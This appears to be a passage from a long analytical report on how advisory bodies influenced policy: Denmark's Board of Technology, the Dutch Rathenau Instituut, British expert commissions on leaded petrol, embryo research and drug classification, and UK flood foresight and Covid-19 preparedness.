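The Danish government proposed the programme on 13 November 1986. Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986) sets out a plan to spend 500 million kroner on biotechnology between 1987 and 1990. The plan included animal husbandry as one of eight subjects and contained no exclusion. No speaker asked for an exclusion at the first reading on 4 December (Folketinget, 1986).

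The restriction appeared on 7 May 1987 in the research committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987). The committee stated that the programme could not support experiments that genetically manipulated humans or higher animals. The committee still allowed work on the cells of higher animals, so the restriction did not exclude all animal gene technology.

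The claim has a timing problem. In the final debate on 21 May, a member of parliament said the Board had "just" held its conference. If "just" means within the previous two weeks, the committee had settled the restriction before the citizens met.

The testimony from the parliamentary debate is no stronger. In Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), two members praised the restriction without mentioning the conference. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said the restriction had come about partly because members had had time to discuss the matter. The only speaker to mention the conference, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, opposed the whole programme. She said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but had all been left in doubt, and argued from this that public debate should come before funding. Parliament approved the programme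 by 103 votes to 6, with her party against.

Several other causes were also likely. Hilden had attended meetings around the country where audiences were terrified by the idea of fantasy animals. In March the environmental group Noah had written to the committee to object to cloning and to growth hormone for cows, and to argue that livestock research already had enough commercial backing. Danish politicians were also already cautious about the technology. In 1986 they had passed a law against releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment without special approval. *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, in The Scientist, called the law unique because other countries had only advisory rules.

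The conference may have added to the general unease, but parliament could easily have adopted the restriction without it. Discussion of the subject also continued. *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver, 1998) lists a final document, published in 1993, from another conference specifically about animals.

In the 1987 decision, the committee did give the Board control of 3 million kroner for the rest of that year and promised 6 million for 1988. The government had planned to spend 5 million a year on public information and technology assessment without putting the Board in charge of the money. This shows that members trusted the Board, but the conference probably did not cause the change, because the Socialist People's Party had already asked for it in December.

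The 1989 panel that warned about employers' use of genetic tests remains a much better example of influence, because negotiators referred to it during talks over the later law.

### What members of parliament made of it

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Simon Joss (1998) studied the conferences' effects more systematically. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. Asking both groups made sense because the Board hoped to reach politicians partly through public debate. Joss concluded that participation should be understood as a facilitating mechanism. That describes a contribution to other people's discussions, which is closer to indirect influence than to citizens' reports producing laws.

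Like the British office's survey of its readers, this kind of survey is better evidence of whether members valued the work than of how they made decisions. There was also little research on what happened inside the conferences. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, observed that they had received wide academic attention but little empirical study.

The Board had more direct ways to reach politicians. It organised one-day hearings, often between two readings of a bill, at which members of parliament questioned experts. It also set up "future panels" of about 20 members from all parties, who worked on one subject for a limited time.

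One such panel studied Denmark's energy system from 2004 to 2007, after energy companies complained that they could not plan without knowing what politicians wanted. The panel held four public hearings. It asked for a scenario in which Denmark would, by 2025, halve its oil use from 2003 levels and its carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 levels. Specialists from four institutions built a computer model to work out how wind power, energy savings, electric vehicles and other measures could achieve this.

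The Board's staff say that all parties supported the scenarios and that the work contributed to negotiations on a national energy strategy in 2007. The timing is consistent with that claim, and the politicians had a reason to read the results because they had helped to frame the question. But the staff do not identify a measure in the strategy that came from the project, and high oil prices and international climate agreements were pushing Denmark in the same direction. The project's clearest result is its model, which others later used for work that included scenarios for a Danish climate commission. Citizens had little part in the project, so even stronger evidence of its influence would not show that consensus conferences worked.

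### Why the Board lost its funding

In 2001 a new right-wing government put the Board on a list of councils to abolish, and parliament saved it, but with a substantially smaller budget. Ten years later parliament did not intervene in time. On 15 November 2011 all eight parties in negotiations over research spending agreed to raise a research reserve by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and to pay for this partly by ending the Board's grant.

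The grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011, so closing the Board would cover only about 3% of the increase. The science minister, Morten Østergaard, said that the parties had not been criticising the Board's work. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), he called the decision a necessary change of priorities.

The reaction suggests that many people outside parliament valued the Board. Three days after the agreement, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, EPTA (2011), protested in an open letter to all members. The government then consulted on a bill to repeal the 1995 act. Of 111 replies, 100 criticised the decision or how the parties had made it, and only one supported abolition. Many respondents pointed out that nobody had evaluated the Board first. The critics included universities, trade unions, industry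 and the Lord Mayor of Copenhagen.

In January 2012 the Board proposed becoming a private foundation, and the minister accepted. The foundation took over the Board's work on 20 June. It is non-profit but has to earn its income from projects and donations. It received about €1 million, most of a year's state grant, to cover the change and its expected early losses. The Board had earned roughly as much from outside projects as it received from the state, so the foundation expected to begin with about half the Board's turnover.

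The government helped to pay for the Board's successor, which is consistent with the minister's explanation, since a government that wanted to silence the Board is unlikely to have done so. But he offered no lasting support. In *Svar på L 79*, Østergaard (2012) said that a fixed state grant would defeat the purpose of the saving. He also rejected the Board's suggestion that politicians should create a special programme or fund for its kind of work. Parliament could buy the foundation's services if it wanted them.

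The need for money therefore explains why the parties were looking for cuts, but not why they chose this one. The parties could easily have found such a small sum elsewhere if any of them had insisted. The three parties then in government were the same three whose politicians had founded the Board.

A likely reason is that the Board had lost its close connection with members of parliament. They no longer had a committee to oversee it and could not sit on its governing board. Their requests for hearings had also fallen sharply over the previous five years, which the Board's staff blame on the growing division between left and right. The consultation showed that the Board had many supporters, but few of them took part in the negotiations. Members of the US Congress had been similarly distant from their own technology assessment office before they closed it in 1995.

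The staff point out that politicians cannot abolish a private foundation. That protects the organisation, but parliament no longer has any guarantee of advice. A foundation that depends on paying clients may also find it harder to study subjects that no client wants to fund.

### The Rathenau Instituut

The Dutch office has a similar double task. It began in the 1980s under the name NOTA and was one of the models for the Danish Board. Van Est, Ganzevles and Nentwich, two of whom have worked on the office's studies, list parliament, the government and the wider public as the office's clients in *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms*. Its funding is connected to the government and the scientific community. No serving members of parliament sit on its board, so parliament influences it mainly as a client.

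The institute reaches the public more through its own research and publications than through Danish-style citizens' panels. Its project on the global trade in human biological material, for example, produced a book and a television documentary. Since 2004 it has also had a department that studies the science system, which gives the government another reason to use its work.

The institute's 2003 advice on biotechnology shows how this position can help. Parliament had asked the government for a single ethical framework, but the institute reported that most of the people it consulted preferred a regular analysis of trends. The responsible state secretary then proposed a trend analysis every two years.

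Regular evaluation may help explain why the Rathenau Instituut outlasted the Danish Board. A government-appointed committee evaluates the institute every five years, so a minister who wanted to close it would have to deal with a recent assessment of its work. The Danish parties had no such assessment in 2011. An evaluation might not have saved the Board, but it would have made a quick decision harder to defend.

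An advisory office can apparently function without serving politicians on its board, as the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices did, but giving them seats does not guarantee its survival. The Flemish technology assessment office, which also worked to stimulate public debate, was abolished in 2012 even though members of parliament held half the seats on its board. The Danish Board lost its public status the same year.

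## British expert commissions: leaded petrol, embryo research and drug classification

British governments often ask a commission of outside experts to study a difficult subject and report to ministers. These commissions are separate from the government's own foresight programme and its emergency science advice. Ministers have no legal duty to consult most of them. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is an exception, because the law requires ministers to seek its advice before they change how a drug is classified. Yet ministers rejected its best-known advice, while two commissions they had no duty to consult, one on leaded petrol and the other on embryo research, had their advice adopted.

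### Lead in petrol

Harold Wilson's government created the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 1970. Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006), in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, call it a "committee of experts" rather than an "expert committee", because its part-time members came from many disciplines. It normally chose its own topics, and by custom the government published a detailed response within a year.

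Oil companies added lead to petrol to raise its octane rating, and by the late 1970s many people feared that the exhaust fumes harmed children's intelligence. In 1980 a working party appointed by the health department could not reach clear conclusions about small amounts of lead but still recommended reducing the lead in petrol, according to a publication of the Oxford Lead Symposium. In May 1981 the government decided to cut the maximum from 0.40 to 0.15 grams per litre by the end of 1985. A European directive prevented member states from setting a lower limit.

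The Campaign for Lead-free Air (CLEAR) began in January 1982 with £250,000 from its founder, Godfrey Bradman. Wilson (1989), who ran the campaign, recalls that on its first day two ministers wrote to every member of parliament calling its demands unrealistic. A junior environment minister later accused the campaign of "extremist pressure". The commission had already asked the public in September 1981 which kinds of pollution worried them, and lead had stood out in the replies. It had planned to cover lead in a broader report, but decided to publish separately and sooner because the public was anxious about it.

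The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Lead in the Environment* (1983) argued for a larger safety margin without relying on proof that ordinary exposure harmed children. The average person in Britain had about a quarter of the blood-lead concentration at which signs of poisoning occasionally appeared, and the commission knew of no other toxin that was so widespread and so close to a harmful level. It also found no compelling reason to keep lead in petrol, since unleaded would cost drivers at most a few pence more. It recommended that the government start negotiations at once to remove the directive's lower limit on lead, and that all new petrol cars run on unleaded by 1990 at the latest.

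The commission published the report on 18 April 1983. At 3.31 that afternoon the environment secretary, Tom King, began a statement to the House of Commons in which he accepted the recommendations on petrol (Hansard, 1983). Wilson puts the interval between publication and response at 30 minutes, and a New Zealand newspaper report, *Britain bans petrol lead to protect children, but N.Z. not following suit*, puts it at under an hour. The speed is less impressive than it sounds because the opposition's spokesman, Gerald Kaufman, thanked the commission for an advance copy, and King had evidently read the report beforehand too.

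The timing and content of the decision support the claim of direct influence. Ministers had resisted eliminating lead for 15 months, and King then adopted the commission's specific plan, including the European negotiations and talks with industry on a timetable. Testimony differed on how much had changed. Kaufman called the decision a U-turn, while King presented it as the next step in his existing policy. Eldon Griffiths, a Conservative who had once dealt with the subject in the same department, congratulated King on overcoming the resistance of the oil and car industries, which Griffiths had failed to do.

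There were several other possible causes. CLEAR had kept the subject in the news, Labour had promised to eliminate lead, and a general election was seven weeks away, although nobody had yet called it. According to the commission's report, a European Commission working group was considering exhaust limits that might require catalytic converters, which leaded petrol damages, and the European Parliament was about to debate a resolution to put unleaded petrol on sale from 1985. King mentioned a press report that German carmakers had just asked their government to go lead-free.

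Britain would therefore probably have given up leaded petrol within a few years anyway. The commission probably made the government press for the change early, when no other western European government officially favoured it and Britain itself had helped to put the lower limit in the directive. Wilson says Britain would not have decided in 1983 without Bradman. This is compatible with the commission's claim to credit, because the campaign made the old policy uncomfortable and the commission gave ministers a way to abandon it without giving in to people they had called extremists.

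Carrying out the advice also took much longer than accepting it. In October 1983 a minister told the Commons that there was "no practicable alternative" to a European agreement (Hansard). By July 1984 every member of the European Community had agreed to introduce unleaded petrol (Hansard, *Lead-free petrol*). But British drivers began to switch only in 1987, and leaded petrol stayed on sale until 2000 (Oxford Lead Symposium).

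### Direct hits and slow changes

Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer who served on the commission from 1998 to 2008, later wrote its history. In *The Enigma of Expertise*, a review of the book, Fisher reports that Owens distinguishes "direct hits" from influence that came from "slowly changing the frame". This is close to the distinction between direct and indirect influence, although Owens prefers to think of a continuum of effects. She also found that much of the commission's success came when its recommendations suited the political mood.

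The commission's report on lead had a direct effect on policy, but its fifth report, in 1976, had a slower one. Separate authorities controlled pollution of air, water and land, so a factory could satisfy one of them by moving its waste to where another was responsible. The commission proposed controlling all three together. The government thought this too radical, but Parliament introduced a system of this kind in 1990. That system recognisably matches the commission's proposal, but by then many other people had reached the same idea, so the commission's share of the credit is uncertain.

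The influence of its 2000 report on energy is easier to see. The report proposed that Britain cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, and the government adopted the same figure and date as its goal. Lawton and colleagues, who had all worked for the commission, naturally emphasise such successes, but they also name two reports that had received no government response by 2006. One, from 1994, criticised building roads to meet forecast traffic, and the other, from 2002, dealt with aviation. Acting on either would have required governments to interfere with how people travel, which is politically much harder than changing what refineries put in petrol.

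In an article whose abstract appears in *Experts and environmental law* (2013), Owens attributes the commission's reputation to its mix of expertise, its autonomy, its position within networks and its long life. O'Hare reports in *Knowledge, Expertise and the Policy Process* (2016) that, at a later discussion of the book, Owens added that the commission drew authority from being seen as a scientific body while its members argued across disciplines.

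Even so, the new coalition government announced in July 2010 that it would abolish the commission in 2011. The environment department, Defra (2010), justified the decision by saying that few organisations could offer environmental advice in 1970, whereas the government now had many sources, including the research councils and the Royal Society. Republicans in Congress had made a similar argument against the Office of Technology Assessment. The argument was stronger in Britain, where environmental expertise had grown since 1970. But most of the bodies Defra listed had other main tasks, and it is not obvious that any of them would have chosen an awkward subject unasked and studied it for two years. In the same statement, Defra withdrew funding from the Sustainable Development Commission and mentioned the need to reduce public spending, so the government probably abolished the commission as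 part of a general cut in public bodies, not because of its advice.

### The 14-day limit

The birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, meant that scientists could also study human embryos in the laboratory, which no British law covered. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its July 1984 report made 63 recommendations, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*. The most important were to allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and to create a statutory body to license both that research and fertility treatment.

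The *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) explains how the committee chose its time limit for research on embryos. Development is continuous, so there was no single biological stage at which research had to stop, but the members thought that only a precise limit would calm public anxiety. People who cared only whether an embryo could feel pain suggested a limit based on the development of the nervous system. One version set it a few days before day 22 or 23, to be safe. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days and the British Medical Association 14. The committee set the limit just before the primitive streak forms, at about day 15, because the streak marks the beginning of the embryo's individual development. It wanted research beyond the limit to be a crime.

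The members disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to create embryos specifically for research. Some thought it wrong to create an embryo that had no chance of being implanted, and would have allowed research only on embryos left over from treatment. Others replied that neither kind of embryo would develop into a child, and that research on fertilisation was impossible without creating embryos. A majority recommended allowing research on both kinds.

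Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*). The Act forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which it treats as happening no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in frozen storage. The committee had used the same marker, 14-day limit and exception for freezing. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to issue licences, and it allows research on embryos created for the purpose. According to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which amended the law, Parliament passed the original provisions after considering the committee's report. The British Medical Association had also favoured 14 days, so the limit alone would prove little, but the combination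 is strong evidence of direct influence.

### Why the law took six years

The government welcomed the report on publication (Hansard (1984)), but most members who spoke in the first debates in the Lords and Commons that autumn opposed embryo research altogether. In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos except to help a particular woman become pregnant. It passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. The bill ran out of parliamentary time later that year, but for a while Parliament seemed much more likely to reject the committee's advice than to follow it.

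*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) uses parliamentary records and private papers to explain how opinion changed. The debates alarmed scientists, who began lobbying in late 1984. The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing authority so that research could continue under some supervision until Parliament acted. The lobbyists increasingly emphasised preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an IVF embryo for an inherited disease before transferring it to the womb. In an April 1985 poll, 32% supported embryo research, but 51% did when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases.

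This argument also divided the opponents of research. Powell approved of testing embryos and said his bill would allow it, which cost him the support of some anti-abortion campaigners. Supporters of research replied that nobody could develop the test safely without the experiments he wanted to ban.

Ministers had their own reasons to delay. British governments usually leave matters of conscience to individual members, and this one was reluctant to put forward its own policy on embryos. It published a second consultation document in 1986 and a white paper, a statement of planned legislation, in 1987. It eventually offered Parliament alternative clauses, one permitting research and the other banning it, and let members vote freely. The Commons voted to permit research in April 1990, by 364 votes to 193. Five days earlier, a team led by Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital in London had announced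 the first pregnancies after PGD. Winston thought the news had decisively changed opinion in Parliament, but he had been one of the lobbyists, as had Martin Johnson, who co-wrote the history.

Members who voted for research in 1990 were therefore responding largely to an argument the committee had barely made. Its report gave PGD two paragraphs and judged it unlikely to be feasible for a considerable time. The committee instead contributed a set of rules that hesitant members could accept once they wanted the medical benefits. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the licensing authority as crucial to the Act's passage because it made scientists publicly accountable.

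Without the committee, Britain would probably still have legislated on IVF in some form. But a ban like Powell's was a real possibility, and nothing suggests that Parliament would have produced the same limit and licensing system on its own. The limit and the licensing system have both lasted, and Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the authority has survived proposals to abolish it or merge it with other bodies.

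### The council that ministers must consult

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts controlled drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A. It also established the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before asking Parliament to approve an order moving a drug between classes. Ministers do not have to follow the council's advice. Parliament can bypass the council by passing a new Act, as it did in 2005 when it put fresh magic mushrooms in class A.

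In October 2001 the home secretary, David Blunkett, said he wanted to move cannabis from class B to class C and asked for the council's view. The council agreed in March 2002, and the change took effect in January 2004. Blunkett had announced his preference first, so the decision can't be credited to the council. His successor, Charles Clarke, asked the council to look again in 2005 because of new research on cannabis and mental illness. It recommended no change, and Clarke left cannabis in class C although he had publicly expressed concern about the drug. His decision is better evidence of the council's influence, since he seems to have been leaning the other way.

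Gordon Brown became prime minister in June 2007 and soon ordered another review of cannabis. Before the council had published its findings, he made it clear that he wanted the drug back in class B. In May 2008 the council reported a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and most of its members again recommended class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced on the same day that cannabis would return to class B. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum prison sentence for possession from two years to five. The following month the council recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B because it considered the drug harmful but much less so than heroin or crack cocaine, and Smith rejected that recommendation too.

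David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, had meanwhile published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in every 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 uses. Smith rebuked him in the Commons. In a July 2009 lecture, which the organisers published in October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. On 30 October Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith as home secretary, told him to resign. Five other members of the council left within two weeks.

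### The minister and the scientists

Johnson argued that Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Ministers answer to voters for drug policy, and they may consider matters outside the council's expertise, such as police priorities and how the public will interpret a change. Smith had also argued for caution, because nobody yet knew the long-term effects of the stronger cannabis that had become common. If the council's chair publicly described a drug as safer than its legal class implied, young people might take more notice of him than of the law.

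Nutt and his supporters replied that he had given an academic lecture on published evidence in his own field, after the government had made its decision. They said council members were unpaid and had not given up their right to speak as scientists. They also argued that the classes were meant to reflect harm. If ministers moved drugs between classes to send a message, they said, users who knew the relative risks would stop believing the classification, including its warnings about the most dangerous drugs.

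Johnson had good grounds for claiming the final decision, and few of the scientists disputed it. His dismissal of Nutt is harder to defend, because Nutt's views on relative harm were well known and largely matched the council's official advice. However, Nutt's criticism of a particular decision did go beyond reporting evidence, and a minister could reasonably find it hard to work with him afterwards. Surveys showed cannabis use falling while the drug was in class C. The fall probably had other causes, but it does not support the fear that putting a drug in a lower class sends a message that encourages use.

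In March 2010 the government published its Principles of Scientific Advice to Government. Two months later the Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers, included an instruction to have regard to the principles. Under the principles, advisers are free to publish and discuss their research, but should make clear when they are not speaking for their committee. Ministers should not prejudge advice before they receive it, and should explain publicly why they reject it. Advisers have to accept that science is only part of what ministers must consider. Many scientists objected to a clause under which neither side should undermine mutual trust, because a minister could use it to justify another dismissal.

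The principles do more to protect advisers than to ensure that ministers follow their advice. The council recommended against banning khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, in 2013, and against bringing nitrous oxide under the 1971 Act in 2023. Ministers banned possession of both. When the council recommended a ban that ministers already wanted, on the stimulant mephedrone in March 2010, the law changed in less than three weeks. One member resigned in protest, complaining that political and media pressure had rushed the council.

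The duty to consult was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain why ministers followed some of the advice and rejected the rest. Whether ministers already shared the council's aim explains much more, although Clarke's decision is an exception. The other two commissions fit this pattern. By 1983 the government and the opposition both wanted less lead in the air and disagreed mainly about speed and cost, which the commission could examine. The Warnock committee's rules became law only after most MPs had accepted the purpose of embryo research. Smith and the council, however, disagreed about what drug classes were for, and better evidence about harm could not settle that.

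The duty still has some practical value because it forces ministers to obtain an expert opinion that may embarrass them, and it can delay them. When the council's veterinary member resigned in March 2010, lawyers and journalists questioned whether the mephedrone ban could lawfully go ahead, because the 1971 Act required the council to include someone with veterinary experience. Parliament removed that requirement the following year.

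## British foresight and emergency science advice: floods and the pandemic

British ministers consult independent commissions, but they also take advice from scientists inside the government. The most senior is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who heads the Government Office for Science. The adviser oversees the Foresight programme, which studies problems that may take decades to develop. The adviser also chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings experts together once a crisis has begun. The government later added the AI Security Institute to this system. None of these advisers can order a department to act.

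The Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments, also runs a national risk assessment of emergencies that could occur within about two to five years. The full version is classified, but a public version is published as the National Risk Register. As the UK Government (2025) explains in its reply to the first report of the Covid-19 public inquiry, every risk in the assessment has a lead department that must make sure plans exist. Yet the government acted on a 2004 warning about floods much more fully than on its warnings about pandemics.

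### The 2004 flooding study

David King, then the chief adviser, relaunched Foresight in 2002 after an earlier version, based on seminars, lost momentum. Flooding was one of its first subjects. King asked how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion might change over the next century, and how the government and companies could best respond. About 60 experts worked on the study, and Defra, the environment department, sponsored it.

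The researchers began with the forces that could change flood risk, such as heavier rain, higher seas and building on floodplains. Expert panels judged how strongly each would act in four possible futures, and a computer model produced maps and damage estimates. The futures differ in whether power lies with international institutions or with national and local ones, and in whether people put consumption or community first. Foresight's *Future Flooding*, the summary of the study, pairs each future with a level of greenhouse gas emissions.

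| Scenario | Values and government | Emissions | Economic growth per year | Newly developed land per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | Consumerist, international | High | 3.5% | 6,000 hectares |
| National Enterprise | Consumerist, national | Medium-high | 2% | 4,500 hectares |
| Local Stewardship | Community-minded, local | Medium-low | 1.25% | 1,000 hectares |
| Global Sustainability | Community-minded, international | Low | 2.75% | 3,000 hectares |

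At the time, floods caused an average of £1.4 billion of damage a year, and the country spent a further £800 million managing them. If policies and spending stayed the same, annual losses would rise by the 2080s in all four futures, by less than £1 billion in Local Stewardship and by about £27 billion in World Markets. But World Markets would also have the fastest economic growth. Relative to national income, the losses would be heaviest in National Enterprise, which has considerable climate change and weaker growth.

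The team also estimated that a mixture of flood defences, planning rules, water storage and other measures could cut the worst annual river and coastal flood damage from about £20 billion to about £2 billion. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. The annual bill was probably the most useful figure for ministers. Annual spending would have to grow by £10 million to £30 million each year, from about £500 million to between £700 million and £1.1 billion after 20 years. The researchers took care to persuade the Treasury that it could manage this increase.

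### Tracing the study into spending and law

Defra took over when the researchers finished. Its minister, Elliot Morley, prepared an action plan and promised to use the findings in a 20-year strategy. Defra chaired the strategy's oversight committee and invited the study's lead expert to join. The strategy, *Making Space for Water*, followed in 2005. Officials also used the study to justify new planning guidance on building in flood-risk areas.

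In 2007 the Treasury announced that spending on flooding and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million in 2007-08 to £800 million in 2010-11. The Government Office for Science's *Foresight Project* (2011), a review of the study's effects, presents this increase as the most striking effect and says the Treasury directly credited the study. The quoted Treasury statement is less conclusive. It starts partway through a sentence and includes the word "both", so the Treasury evidently credited a second source too. The announcement also came a few months after the severe floods of summer 2007, which would have made it hard to refuse more money.

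The £800 million roughly fits the growth in spending that the study suggested, after allowing for inflation, but the suggested range was wide enough to fit many budgets. The size of the increase therefore does not show whether the study influenced it.

The study's link to the Flood and Water Management Act 2010 is easier to document. The 2009 draft bill used the study's figures for expected flood damage per property, and Defra confirmed that officials had used the study to develop the Act. This shows that the study informed the legislation, but not that any provision would have been different without it. Ministers also had the Pitt Review, which drew lessons from the 2007 floods.

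*From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of the study's influence. Three of its four authors had worked on the study, but they left the document searches and the survey to Oxford researchers who had not. The researchers wrote to 23 people, and 15 replied. John Harman, who had chaired the Environment Agency, said that without the study the agency's changes in practice would have taken much longer, and the government would probably have found some of them, such as moving coastal defences, "wholly unacceptable".

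Even so, Penning-Rowsell and colleagues conclude that the study "did not create policy change". They think it gave legitimacy and momentum to changes that had already begun. The government had called for a more strategic approach in 1993, and floods in 1998 and 2000 had worried politicians. There is therefore a good case that the study shaped the 2005 strategy and probably brought it forward, but a weaker case that it led to the extra money. One respondent pointed out that later spending cuts went against the study's advice on funding.

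Claims about more recent spending are weaker still. The Royal Geographical Society's *Reducing the human misery and financial cost of future floods* links the research to £2.5 billion of capital funding for flood defences between 2015-16 and 2020-21. But it also mentions a 2016 inquiry and the society's own policy briefing, and by then the study was more than a decade old.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

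The government had plenty of warning before Covid-19 that a pandemic was possible. Pandemic influenza had been at the top of the risk register for years, the health department was responsible for planning, and the government had a flu strategy from 2011. Foresight had also published a study of infectious diseases in 2006. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues found that this study had more Google results than the flooding study, though that is a crude measure of attention.

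In 2016 Britain tested its plans in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu outbreak. Peters, in the local government magazine The MJ, quotes the final report's conclusion that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government, which would have to carry out part of any response.

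In 2018 and 2019 officials had to plan for shortages of medicine, food and fuel in case Britain left the European Union without an agreement. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the Inquiry found that the government put this planning ahead of carrying out the recommendations from Cygnus.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on preparedness in July 2024. It can compel witnesses to give evidence, but it cannot make the government accept its recommendations. Its *Module 1* (2024) has a section on past exercises headed "A lack of action". NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) lists among the Inquiry's findings that the authorities had paid too little attention to systems for testing, tracing and isolating people.

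The Inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it had prepared only for influenza, according to Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024). City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry as finding that the government "virtually abandoned" the 2011 plan when the pandemic arrived.

Acting on Cygnus would have closed some gaps that matter in any severe outbreak, but it would not have corrected the assumption that the disease would be flu. The flood researchers looked for measures that worked in several different futures, whereas the national risk assessment relied too heavily on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. The UK Government replied that its guidance already requires departments to consider several, but it kept the reasonable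 worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities.

### Scientific advice during the emergency

In a health emergency, England's Chief Medical Officer chairs SAGE jointly with the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The group's membership changes with the emergency, because a flood and a new virus require different experts.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published on 20 November 2025, examined how ministers used SAGE's advice. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of Britain's four governments as often "too little, too late". The Inquiry found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports the Inquiry's finding that slow action could have caused more than 20,000 deaths.

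In its March reply, the UK Government (2026) says the Inquiry exposed a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. This is frank, but ministers lost little by saying it, because an earlier government run by another party had made the decisions. Outsiders also had trouble judging at the time whether ministers were following the advice, because the government began publishing it only on 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

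Several of the Inquiry's recommendations would widen SAGE's membership and make its work easier to check. The Inquiry recommended a register of experts, with open calls for applications, and a place on SAGE for representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start of an emergency. It also recommended that governments publish technical advice promptly and pay experts whose work for SAGE takes them away from their jobs.

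The UK Government already keeps a register but treats open applications as a longer-term ambition. It now invites the chief scientific advisers of the three devolved governments to observe from the outset. It promises to publish advice as soon as practicable, although future ministers could withhold advice they thought would cause harm if published. It will review experts' terms by 2027 and may compensate their employers.

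These changes may improve the advice, but they do little to make ministers respond faster. Changes to how the government makes decisions in a crisis are more relevant to that. Its crisis manual, revised in April 2025, recommends one committee of ministers for strategy and another for operations. In a long emergency, a central taskforce would support both committees and coordinate policy and data.

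### What the government changed afterwards

The Inquiry made ten recommendations on preparation in its first report and gave the government six months to respond. In January 2025 the government accepted many of them. It had already created a single ministerial committee for resilience and set aside £460 million for health protection and pandemic preparedness. It also agreed to hold regular exercises and to make more use of "red teams", groups assigned to challenge official plans.

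The government did not accept the Inquiry's main proposal about ownership. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to replace lead departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government gave the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept the lead departments because they know their subjects best. That expertise is a good reason to let the health department plan for disease, but a weaker reason to rely on that department for the whole response, because a pandemic also closes schools and businesses, which other departments oversee.

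The government also declined to commit to an independent statutory body to advise on and assess preparedness. It accepted the need for independent advice, but stressed that ministers must remain responsible for policy and money, and said it would look for another solution. It pointed to eight new expert groups, each with an independent chair, that will challenge the national risk assessment. These groups may well improve the assessment, but the proposed body would also have examined whether the country was ready, which was the more serious problem after Cygnus.

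In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, and in March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy. The Inquiry had asked for findings within three months of each exercise, but the government promised the Pegasus report for winter 2026. It has also responded to the Inquiry's next two reports. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) covers healthcare, and its *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026) covers vaccines and treatments.

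People outside the government can now track the recommendations more easily than they could after Cygnus. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard, which officials redesigned in November 2026. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK, a campaign group, also publishes its own ratings. Its *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (September 2026) rated 11 of the first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as making moderate progress and six as making little progress, and counted six as rejected. These ratings are the group's own judgement, but it has no reason to flatter the government, so the favourable ones are fairly credible.

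### Does a warning need an owner or another disaster?

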